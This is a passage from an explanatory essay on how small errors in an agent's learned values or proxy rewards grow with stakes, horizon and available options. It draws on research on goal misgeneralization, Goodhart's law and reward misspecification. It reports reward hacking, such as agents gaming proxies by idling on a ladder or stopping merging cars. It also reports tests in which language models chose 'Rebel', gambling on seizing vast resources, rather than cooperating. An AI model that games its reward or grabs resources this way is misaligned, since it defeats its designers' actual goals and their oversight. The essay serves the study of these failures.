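The guarantee also weakens if the adversary is imperfect or the agent cannot tell situations apart. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound becomes ε + η. If the agent must choose between two identical-looking doors, one of which hides a reward of 1, it has to guess and cannot reduce its worst-case regret below 0.5. It could then lose up to 0.5 in other situations without increasing its worst-case regret. One remedy is to keep reducing regret in those situations after the unavoidable regret has reached its minimum.

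The adversary must target high regret rather than low return. An adversary that looks for the lowest return will choose mazes in which no route leads to the cheese, from which the agent can learn nothing. These mazes have no regret, because the agent's return and the best possible return are both zero. In the corner game, for most values of α, about 80% of the mazes stored by adversaries that targeted low return were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the usual mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in the usual mazes.

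Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions of regret-based training. Prioritized level replay stores the mazes where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on those. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the stored mazes. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. The researchers compared a realistic estimate, the best return the agent had achieved in that maze, with an exact figure calculated by a separate algorithm.

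In most cases, both methods picked out distinguishing mazes far more often than chance, which kept agents on the intended goal at values of α where ordinary training failed. In the corner game, every version succeeded at α = 1%. With the exact figure, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. The extra work nearly doubled the training time. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, they found that some trained agents still failed at certain positions.

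ACCEL's main failure was in keys and chests, the game that most resembles a stale instrumental drive. With the realistic estimate, which measures regret against the agent's own best past return, it did worse there than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so an agent rarely gets a high return in one by luck. Its best past return is then too low a benchmark, and the estimate understates its regret.

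This weakness is likely to matter more outside small mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that regret can't be computed exactly in complex environments because doing so requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use rough substitutes. The paper instead favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may be a poor way to find a wrong goal, since an agent that always ignores the cheese never solves the mazes that would correct it. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, increasingly so as environments grow. Their own estimate did better in their experiments. If the improvement carries over to keys and chests, it would address the cause of ACCEL's failure there.

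An estimate of regret helps only if the adversary has distinguishing situations to choose from. In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations could not turn a usual maze into a distinguishing one, so at α = 0 it had no distinguishing mazes to select. When the researchers allowed alterations that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even at α = 0. Designers therefore need a simulator that can produce the situations that expose the proxy, though they do not need to know the proxy in advance. They also need a reward that is correct in those situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

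### What the agents had learned to value

None of these experiments identified a stored value for keys inside an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy in their keys game as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. Dividing by η gives V + δW, where V is the reward for chests, W is the number of keys and δ = (1 − η)/η. They never estimated η for a trained agent, so the size of the valuation error is unknown. A small error would be enough to cause detours. Going 20 moves out of the way for a surplus key lowers the value of the last chest by about 2%, so an agent would make the detour whether δ was slightly above 0.02 or as high as 5. An agent that had only learned to collect keys first and open chests afterwards might behave in much the same way.

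Langosco and colleagues examined cached values in CoinRun. Their agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, whose cached estimates of each situation's value guide the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

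The critic had learned to value the wall, but the actor had learned to move right, so predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's values would have given the wrong answer. The experiment also weakens the simplest account of a stale drive, in which an agent acts on a stored value for something that used to be a means to an end. An actor can learn a tendency in training that its critic's stored values do not explain.

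Attempts to look inside other agents have had mixed results. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines a network that plays the game from which Langosco and colleagues adapted keys and chests. Parts of the network mark where uncollected objects are, and their activity changes as the agent collects them. This is evidence that the network tracks its targets, which is different from storing how much each one is worth. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a largely unsuccessful search for representations of instrumental goals in a larger network that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The paper concludes that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes, at least some of which could be redirected, but no long-range reasoning about goals that could be redirected in the same way.

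The first theorem leaves open what goal an agent is likely to learn, and experiments on behaviour have made more progress on that question. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually generalized by shape instead. Which feature an agent generalizes by seems to depend on details of the network and the game.

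Brown and Young also found that existing values can make new ones harder to learn. When the second goal shared a colour or shape with the first, agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. They relate this to gradient starvation, in which a network's reliance on one feature suppresses its learning of others. A similar process could explain why a mouse trained on 15,000 mazes did not learn to follow the cheese. Once running to the corner earns nearly all the available reward, the mouse has little to gain from learning anything else.

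They then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method represents the agent by a few numbers that roughly describe how strongly different features attract it, and simulates how training would change those numbers. It predicted the choices of trained agents well, including agents with types of training history they had not used to fit it. This suggests that the goals agents learn from ambiguous training are at least partly predictable. However, every object in these mazes was either a goal or a distraction, and none was a means of reaching another, so the method has not been tested on a case like the keys.

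## What larger stakes and longer horizons do to the loss

The argument's fourth premise is that an error that does little harm in training does far more harm in deployment. Multiplying everything at stake leaves a small loss just as small in proportion, so larger stakes are a weaker reason to expect this than they seem.

Suppose the delivery robot exceeds the best amount of fuel by x litres, and let V = −x²/2 and W = x. If the robot starts carrying cargo that is k times as valuable, the designer's objective becomes kV. The loss then depends on whether the robot's preference for fuel also grows. The last two columns assume δ = 0.2.

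| Liking for fuel | The robot maximizes | Excess fuel | Loss | Loss at k = 1 | Loss at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | kV + δW | δ/k | δ²/(2k) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Grows with the stakes | kV + kδW | δ | kδ²/2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Grows with their square | kV + k²δW | kδ | k³δ²/2 | 0.02 | 20,000 |

If the robot's liking stays the same, the loss falls as the stakes rise, because higher stakes sharpen the peak of the designer's objective and the robot ends up closer to that peak.

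If the liking grows in proportion to the stakes, the robot still takes 0.2 litres too many, and the loss rises to 2. But everything else is also 100 times as large, and the designer would lose the same amount by running 100 such robots at the original stakes. This case is the more natural one when W is money or another resource, because a larger deal usually brings more of both the resource and what it buys.

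Choices between separate actions follow the same pattern. In the earlier choice between action A, worth 10 in V, and action B, worth 9.9 but with one more unit of W, an agent with δ = 0.2 picks B and loses 0.1. If only V becomes ten times as large, the gap in V grows to 1 and the agent switches to A, so higher stakes remove the loss. If W also becomes ten times as large, the agent still picks B and loses 1 out of a possible 100, the same 1% as before.

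### When higher stakes do lead to disaster

The last row of the table shows one way higher stakes can turn a trivial error into a disaster. When W grows faster than V, the robot strays further as the stakes rise, and at k = 100 it takes 20 litres too many. This can happen when the designer's need has a limit but W does not. For example, a clinic may need only 1,000 doses of a vaccine. If its purchasing agent likes having doses, buying another million adds nothing to V but a great deal to W.

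A threshold can also make the loss jump. Suppose the robot cannot take off with more than 1 litre of excess fuel. A robot whose liking for fuel grows in proportion to the stakes always takes 0.2 litres too much, so it stays below the threshold. It fails only if the threshold drops below 0.2 litres, for instance because heavier cargo leaves enough spare lift for only 0.1 litres of excess fuel.

If the outcome is irreversible, the loss includes everything the robot would have achieved later. A robot that cannot take off loses one trip, worth perhaps 100, but a robot that crashes with 1,000 trips ahead of it loses 100,000. Even a 0.01% chance of a crash then means an expected loss of 10, 500 times the original loss of 0.02.

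Thresholds and irreversible outcomes are mainly a danger to agents that fail to foresee them. The robot's 0.2 litres of extra fuel are worth only 0.04 to it, so it would leave the fuel behind if it knew about the risk of a crash. For a small δ to cause a disaster, the agent must misjudge the danger, act on a cached value, or stand to gain a very large amount of W.

### Errors in stored values over longer horizons

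A longer horizon gives an agent more occasions to make the same mistake. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound the loss this can cause. Their agent stores a value for every situation, and each value is wrong by at most ε. The agent otherwise knows how its environment works and always picks the action that looks best. They prove the bound by considering the situation where the agent's loss, L, is greatest.

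1. The agent picks an action that looks at least as good as the best one. The situations that follow may look better than they are by ε, and those that would follow the best action may look worse by ε. These errors lie one step ahead, so the mistake costs at most 2γε.
2. The agent then faces a new situation, in which it can again lose at most L. Discounting makes this worth at most γL now.
3. L is therefore at most 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

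The bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. *Upper bounds on policy loss* derives a similar bound, 2ε/(1 − γ), for an agent that stores a value for each action and needs no model of its environment. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for tasks with a fixed length and no discounting.

These are worst cases, but a simple agent can reach them. Suppose an agent rents a storage unit it no longer needs and can give up for free. The rent is 0.018 per step and γ is 0.9. The true value is 0 with or without the unit, but the agent's stored value is 0.01 too high with it and 0.01 too low without it. Keeping the unit one more step appears to be worth −0.018 + 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.009. Giving it up appears to be worth 0.9 × (−0.01), which is also −0.009. Because the options tie, the agent may keep the unit forever, and the discounted rent adds up to 0.18, or 18 times the error. At γ =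 0.99, a rent of 0.0198 also produces a tie, and the total loss is 198 times the error.

Most agents should do better than the storage agent, which errs in the most expensive direction at every step and never learns from the rent it pays. If it kept updating its stored values, it would soon learn that having the unit was worth less than it had estimated.

The increase from 18ε to 198ε is also much smaller relative to the highest possible return. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, that return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the bound rises only from 1.8ε to 1.98ε as a share of it. The share grows much more if the errors grow along with the values, which is plausible because each value then sums up more of the future. If every stored value may be wrong by 1% of the highest possible return, the bound is 18% of that return at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 198%, which guarantees nothing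 because the loss can't exceed 100%.

The loss from a valuation error is easier to bound if the agent plans accurately. Suppose the agent can gain at most one unit of W per step. Its extra W over the whole horizon is at most 1/(1 − γ), so it loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in V. This bound is ten times as high at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, but in both cases it is a share δ of the highest possible return. As with higher stakes, a longer horizon increases the total loss without increasing the proportion lost, provided that gains in V and W add up over time.

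Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of discounted return can hide a complete failure. Suppose a mouse is 50 moves from cheese that gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value of the cheese is about 0.005, so a mouse that never reaches it loses almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the same mouse loses about 0.6. Training with a short horizon may therefore tolerate an error that is serious to a designer who cares about a longer horizon.

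### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found that when an agent learns by imitating an expert, its losses can grow faster than the length of the task. The agent they consider errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and so may go on making mistakes until the task ends.

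If each step off course adds at most 1 to the loss, the total loss over T steps is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that remain afterwards. If the learner has also trained in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and can recover from any one mistake with little added loss, the total is roughly Tε.

| Steps (T) | T²ε, without correction | Tε, with correction |
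|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The table uses ε = 0.0001. At 1,000 steps, the uncorrected learner could lose a tenth of what is at stake, even though it makes only one mistake in 10,000 choices in familiar situations. The T² figure is again a worst case, because many mistakes leave an agent close to where it would have been anyway.

Ross and Bagnell's learner makes occasional mistakes, whereas an agent with a valuation error errs in the same direction every time. Their result still applies in one respect, because an agent's own behaviour can take it out of the situations it trained on, as when Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent cleared its forest. A longer task can therefore produce a distribution shift without any outside change.

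### Small losses that compound

The proportion lost can also rise over time if each loss reduces later gains. Suppose an agent's capital grows by 10% per step and the designer cares only about the final amount. The agent diverts 2% of each step's growth to something it likes, so its capital grows by 9.8%. After 10 steps it has about 1.8% less than it would have had otherwise. The shortfall is about 17% after 100 steps and about 84% after 1,000. If the capital grew by a fixed amount per step, the agent would lose 2% of the growth over any horizon.

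A small δ would not lead a far-sighted agent to behave like this. Over 1,000 steps, the agent diverts a total of about 2% of its final capital, while the designer loses about five times that capital. An agent that planned over the whole period would prefer constant diversion to full reinvestment only if δ were above about 250. The example better describes an agent that picked up the habit of diverting in short tasks, where it did little harm, and never recalculated when the tasks became longer.

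Growth of 10% per step also cannot continue for long, since 1,000 steps would multiply the capital by about 10⁴¹. If growth stops at some ceiling, the agent that diverts 2% gets there only about 2% later, after 1,020 steps instead of 1,000. Its loss stays large only if the delay matters, for instance because of a deadline or because faster rivals take what it would have gained. Growth may also give the agent choices it never had in training, which is a separate source of loss.

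### Does behaviour learned at low stakes carry over?

Developers often cannot train an AI system on its most important decisions, because mistakes there would do too much harm. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attitude to risk learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. It followed up a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, to train AI systems to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. A system with the wrong goals, whether or not it valued resources for their own sake, might then accept a modest payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on seizing far more.

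The target was an agent with utility −e^(−0.01x), where x is the change in its wealth in dollars. It prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost nothing to its utility.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it prizes up to 10^98 times larger. It could choose "Cooperate" for a better chance of a smaller prize, or "Rebel" for a worse chance of a much larger one. Before training, it chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time.

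Training on worked answers raised this rate to about 70%, as did a variant that included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, raised it to 39%. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different rates for the three training methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and reports that steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma models.

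Much of the low-stakes lesson therefore carried over, but even the best versions rebelled about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training does not yet work consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated the three training methods on four newer models. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices at medium stakes (prizes up to about $1 million) and at astronomical stakes.

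| Model | Before training | Worked answers | Worked answers with ties | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 → 41 | 71 → 69 | 54 → 46 | 50 → 41 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18 → 4 | 65 → 63 | 62 → 58 | 18 → 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 → 6 | 25 → 12 | 20 → 12 | 45 → 39 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 → 3 | 59 → 34 | 90 → 87 | 21 → 4 |

Each result comes from one training run and at most 200 questions, so small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that models fail for different reasons. Gemma-4-12B, trained on worked answers, did nearly as well at astronomical stakes as at medium ones, so most of its failures had little to do with the size of the stakes. Gemma-4-31B, given the same training, became much less reliable as the stakes rose, although adding tied options almost eliminated the drop.

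Question format also mattered. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and asked how much of a budget to gamble, models trained by these methods often bet all of it. The worked answers had spelled out the utility calculation, and a model that has learned a formula can apply it to numbers of any size. The models may therefore have succeeded on the original questions more because they learned the arithmetic than because their attitude to resources changed.

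Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. The best version of Gemma-4-31B cooperated 97% of the time at astronomical stakes. However, its training prompts ranged from trivial decisions to enormous ones, so this result does not test generalization from low stakes to high. The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which suggests that changing a model's risk preferences can also change its time preferences.

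Low-stakes training can also miss a small error that dominates at high stakes. Suppose an agent has the target utility plus a slight liking for money itself, worth one millionth of a unit per dollar. On a $100 prize, this liking adds 0.0001 to a utility gain of about 0.63, so hardly any low-stakes choice would reveal it. On a $1 billion prize, it adds 1,000, while the target utility can never rise by more than 1, so W has outgrown V. The agent would give up a sure $1,000 for a chance of the billion only slightly better than 0.1%, whereas an agent with exactly the target utility would want a chance of more than 99.99%. Such a liking would make a model rebel more often as the stakes rose, as Gemma-4-31B did, but so would confusion over unfamiliar numbers.

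### How untrained attitudes change with the stakes

Some models change their attitude to risk without any training of this kind. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered six models a choice between a sure amount and a hypothetical gamble. The gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average payoff, and the researchers raised that average from $10 to $10 million.

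Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral as the stakes grew, valuing the gamble at about its average payoff. The four frontier models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the gamble. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount rose from 10% to 24%.

For a user who wants the highest average payoff, this caution is an error, and a $10 test would miss it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The average loss can still be small relative to the gamble's value. If the sure amounts on offer are spread evenly between the gamble's two payoffs, an 8% discount loses an average of 0.3% of the gamble's value per choice, and a 24% discount loses 2.9%. For a gamble worth $10 million, that is about $32,000 and $288,000.

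Mikaelson and colleagues also tested scenarios in which an outcome below a stated threshold would cause a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Some models appeared to treat the threshold as a strict limit, and rewording the prompt barely changed their choices. A clearly stated threshold may therefore deter a model, but this helps little when nobody has told the model where the threshold is.

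Models do not always adjust their behaviour to the stakes as much as they should. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) kept the questions fixed and varied the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Models tended to answer too often when mistakes carried heavy penalties and to refuse too often when the penalties were light. Telling them about the penalties made little difference. In one set of medical questions, it raised a model's high-risk score only from 0.138 to 0.155.

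Each of these experiments involves a single decision, so errors have no time to accumulate. Shah and colleagues' shield game tests a longer horizon, but the extra time also let the agents destroy the monsters, so the game does not separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of shields losing their purpose.

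## What a larger set of options does to the loss

A larger set of options gives the agent new things to do, while higher stakes change how much its existing options are worth. When the set grows, the best choice under V + δW can jump to an option far from anything the agent chose in training. The quadratic loss formula cannot predict such a jump because it describes V only near V's peak.

Suppose each trip by the delivery robot is again worth V = 100 − (x − 10)² to the designer, and the robot also values each litre of fuel at δ = 0.2. The robot takes 10.1 litres, and the designer loses 0.01. Then a fuel depot opens where the robot can park instead of making the trip. Parking is worth nothing to the designer, but it gives the robot all the fuel in the depot.

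Under V + δW, the trip scores 102.01, of which 99.99 comes from V and 2.02 from the liking for fuel. The robot still makes the trip when the depot has 510 litres, which scores 102. At 511 litres the depot scores 102.2, so the robot parks, and its loss rises from 0.01 to 100. The robot's behaviour near 10 litres would not be enough to predict where this jump occurs. Multiplying V and W by the same factor would not change the robot's choice between the trip and the depot.

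### A hoarding example

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. An agent has a budget of B units, and spending c of them produces √c in V. Training has left the agent with a spurious liking for the units it keeps, worth 0.05 each, so it maximizes

√c + 0.05(B − c)

The last unit spent adds about 1/(2√c) to V. This is more than 0.05 until c reaches 100, so the agent spends up to 100 units and keeps the rest.

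| Budget | Spent | Kept | V obtained | Best possible V | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 121 | 100 | 21 | 10 | 11 | 9% |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | 100 | 90% |

An agent that trains on budgets of up to 100 units spends everything, so it loses nothing. It would behave the same way with any δ from 0 to 0.05, so training does nothing to reduce the error. As with the surplus keys, the harm appears only when there is a surplus to keep. The agent still plans correctly when it hoards, because with 10,000 units, hoarding scores 505 under V + δW, while spending everything scores only 100.

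If spending c units produces c in V instead of √c, the error never matters. Each unit is then worth 1 if spent and 0.05 if kept, so the agent spends its whole budget, however large.

Diminishing returns are therefore necessary in this example but not sufficient. If V = √c + 0.1c, each unit adds less than the one before but always more than 0.1, and the agent still spends everything. The shape of W matters too. If V = √c but the agent values kept units at only 0.05 times the square root of their number, then whatever the budget, it keeps about 0.25% of the units and loses about 0.12% of the possible V.

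The error starts to do harm when one more unit adds more spurious value than true value, that is, when δ times the marginal value of W exceeds the marginal value of V. For separate options, such as the trip and the depot, the same comparison uses total values instead of marginal ones. A larger set of options is dangerous if it extends into a range where V has levelled off but W is still rising.

### Searching through more options

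An agent may also gain more options of the same kind, as when it can compare 10,000 suppliers instead of 10. The risk then depends on how often an option has an extreme amount of W. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They model the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and prove that the law's force depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. With a long tail, pushing the measure too far can be useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

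A rare option with a large amount of W can outscore the rest even when δ is small. Suppose V is normally distributed across options, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One option in 10,000 also offers 1,000 units of W, and the others offer none. With δ = 0.05, those 1,000 units add 50 to an option's score, more than any likely difference in V.

An agent with 10 options hardly ever sees such an option and obtains an average V of 1.54, almost exactly the best available. With 10,000 options, the best V averages 3.85, but there is a 63% chance that at least one option offers the 1,000 units. The agent takes that option whatever its V, so its average V is only about 1.6, barely more than it obtained with a thousandth as many options. If W instead followed the same normal distribution as V, the agent would lose only about 0.1% of the best V.

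El-Mhamdi and Hoang's setting assumes that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. If neither has a heavy tail, the law is benign, meaning that pushing the measure higher keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between the two fades. If only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the strong form can occur where independence would produce the weak form. Money and computing power are plausible examples of a heavy-tailed W, because the amounts an agent might obtain range over many orders of magnitude.

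A reward for a language model can have the same structure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward for an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer truly is and s is a spurious feature that people's ratings happened to favour. With α = 0.95, this reward is equivalent to V + δW with δ of about 0.05. In a simple example from the paper, training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

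### Treating means as ends

In the hoarding example, W is a quantity that can accumulate. Marklund and colleagues show that a means can cause just as much trouble if the agent can stay at it indefinitely.

Let r be the true reward for being in a state, and let v be the state's value, measured as the total by which future rewards exceed their long-run average under the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

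r̂ = (1 − β)r + βv

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. If β is less than 1, dividing (1 − β)r + βv by 1 − β gives r + δv, where δ = β/(1 − β). This has the same form as V + δW, where W is the credit each state gets for what it leads to.

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

- The common state has a reward of 0. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the instrumental state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
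- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the terminal state, and choosing "stay" keeps it in place.
- The terminal state has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step. The best policy always moves and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

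Suppose the proxy is correct in the common and terminal states but gives a reward of p in the instrumental state. An agent in the instrumental state compares staying with leaving as follows.

1. If it leaves, it spends one step in the terminal state and an average of 1/ε steps in the common state before it gets back.
2. Over those 1 + 1/ε steps, it earns a proxy reward of M.
3. If it stays for the same length of time, it earns p(1 + 1/ε).
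4. It therefore stays if p is greater than M/(1 + 1/ε), which equals Mε/(1 + ε).

With M = 20, the threshold is 1.82 when ε is 1/10 and 0.198 when ε is 1/100. A proxy reward of 0.5 is therefore harmless when ε is 1/10, and the agent earns the best possible average of 1.58. When ε is 1/100, the agent stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step, although it could have averaged 0.19.

The harm depends on the "stay" action. If the agent could not stay in the instrumental state, it would pass through, and a proxy reward of 0.5 would do no harm at any ε. Adding this action can therefore turn a harmless error into the worst possible result.

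### How slight the confusion can be

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, an agent that maximizes the proxy earns an average true reward of −1. Combining their formulas shows that the agent starts to stay when the degree of conflation is roughly ε + 1/M.

| M | ε | Degree of conflation at which the agent stays | Best average reward | Average reward if it stays |
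|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/10 | 0.17 | 1.58 | −1 |
| 20 | 1/100 | 0.061 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | −1 |

The proof uses much more extreme conditions than the result requires. For a conflation of 0.05, it uses ε below 1/60 and M above 3,600, but the formulas show that any M above about 31 is enough at ε = 1/60.

The theorem is consistent with the finding that small errors near a smooth peak do little harm, because the degree of conflation is fixed first and the environment is then chosen to make it ruinous. In any one environment, conflation has no effect on the agent's behaviour until it crosses the threshold, where the loss jumps to its maximum. This jump is a first-order failure in the looser sense.

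The proxy's error is slight compared with the terminal reward, but it is larger than the true penalty for being in the instrumental state. Being in that state has a true reward of −1, and the agent stays only if the proxy reward is above 0, so the proxy must overstate the reward by more than 1, whatever M and ε are. A conflation of 1% can produce an error this large when M is 1,000, because the value of the instrumental state rises with M.

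According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this mistake when states with a high reward are hard to visit often, and some states with a high value are easy to visit often but have a reward well below average. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only their three-state example, and that real rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

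They do point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people's judgements. To finish the level, the agent had to go down a ladder and fetch a key. Instead, it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Finishing would have ended the game and any further reward, but the agent could return to the ladder any number of times.

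A hypothetical AI therapist could fail in the same way. Treatment for compulsive handwashing asks patients to resist the urge to wash, first for about a minute and then for longer. If the AI is rewarded each time a patient resists briefly, and cured patients leave, it gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

### Where a conflated reward can come from

Marklund and colleagues also show how a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce complete conflation. People choose between pairs of short sequences of events, and the method assumes that they prefer the sequence with the higher total reward. But people may also consider what each sequence will lead to, as Alice does if she picks vegetables for her health.

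Suppose a person compares two single steps that start from the same state. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so her choice depends only on the values of the two states that follow. The method treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link every state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1.

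In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the learned reward is 18.6 higher in the instrumental state and 19.8 higher in the terminal state than in the common state. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by moving from the instrumental state to the terminal state, and if it does, it faces a long wait in the common state. It will stay in the instrumental state for any M above about 1.01. When people compare longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause the same failure.

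However, Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues for rewarding progress without changing which policies are best. The method gives the agent a bonus for reaching a useful state and takes it back when the agent leaves. An agent that circles between states gains nothing overall, and one that stays put collects no further bonus. The three-state example is dangerous because the agent can collect the bonus at every step.

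These results concern a faulty reward, so applying them to a drive that an agent learned under a correct reward is an inference. The calculation of the best policy still applies, because it depends only on what the agent maximizes. The effect of training differs, however, because a faulty reward keeps reinforcing the decision to stay, while a correct reward penalizes it at every step. A learned drive could therefore survive only if the agent rarely or never stayed in the instrumental state during training, perhaps because the terminal state was easy to reach or staying was impossible.

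### Leaving part of the goal out

A proxy can also go wrong by omitting something the designer values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce the omitted attributes to keep raising the others.

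Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. V is then 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, V rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the robot continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, V falls to 14.1.

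The platform ends up worse than it began, but the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

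Diminishing returns help to satisfy the compactness condition. The condition holds, for example, if the utility from devoting more resources to each attribute shrinks towards zero, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and the resources needed to raise an attribute never become negligible. The √c in the hoarding example also has diminishing returns, which is why giving more and more to one attribute eventually stops being worthwhile.

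The theorem covers proxies that omit attributes, not proxies that give them slightly wrong weights. If the platform's proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement 10% too much weight, the robot chooses about 5.23 for each of those two and 4.76 for each of the others. V is then 19.98, 0.1% below the maximum. An agent that maximizes V + δW still counts everything in V, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not show that a small δ is ruinous. That would require W to outgrow V, as it does in the hoarding example.

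### Experiments with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents trained on faulty rewards become able to find more strategies. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the game *Riverraid*. They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward each network earned.

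In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never arrived.

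The true reward fell as networks grew under five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply, much as the delivery robot's loss jumps when the depot becomes large enough. Larger networks did not reduce the true reward under the other four proxies. In *Riverraid*, for instance, a proxy that rewarded survival and penalized shooting led larger networks to shoot less, but they survived longer and scored more points.

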